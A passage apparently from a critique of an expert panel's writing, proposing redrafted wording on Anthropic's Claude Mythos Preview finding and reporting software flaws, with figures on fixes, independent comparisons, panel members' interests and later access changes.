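Neither Ottenheimer's post nor the comments below it contain a reply from the panel. The two thematic briefs the panel has issued since July are on other subjects. This silence doesn't mean the panel accepts the criticism, but a public log of challenges and decisions would have shown whether anyone had considered it.

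### The passage redrafted

With the evidence available on 1 July 2026, the panel could have written:

> In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system. Mozilla, which had early access, fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox that month, up from about 22 a month in 2025, and credited Mythos with at least 271. By 22 May, open-source developers had patched at least 97 of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. It is unclear how far these results depend on the most advanced models. The security company AISLE, which has a competing system, showed eight cheaper models the faulty OpenBSD code. One explained the flaw fully, but AISLE did not test whether any could find it unaided. Most also raised false alarms on other, corrected code.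 The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos outperformed the other models it tested in simulated attacks on networks without active defenders.

This passage is much shorter than the box because it omits the benchmark score, the FFmpeg and Linux examples and the general remarks on governance. To keep those examples, the panel would have to attribute them to Anthropic. A line below the passage should also list panel members' interests. One member works for Microsoft, a Glasswing partner, and another for Google DeepMind, which competes with Anthropic.

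The statement about access would have needed a date. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it was adding about 150 organisations to the original 50. According to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, by October the company had merged Glasswing and another programme into three levels of access.

In its log, the panel would record the change to the 1,000% figure as a correction and most of the other changes since July as updates. The first two sentences of the redrafted passage can stay as they are, and the rest would now read:

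By 2 November, Anthropic had listed 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94% of them, but the maintainers of curl, who received less thoroughly checked reports, rejected 19 of the first 25 they decided on. Maintainers had fixed at least 217 of about 5,100 reported flaws, not counting fixes that companies made in their own products. Other models can do some of this work. AISLE, which has a competing system, found that one of eight cheaper models could fully explain the OpenBSD flaw when shown the code. In mid-2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that, on cyber tasks, the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier but were still behind Mythos. No published test has compared Mythos with cheaper models at searching the same complete codebase.
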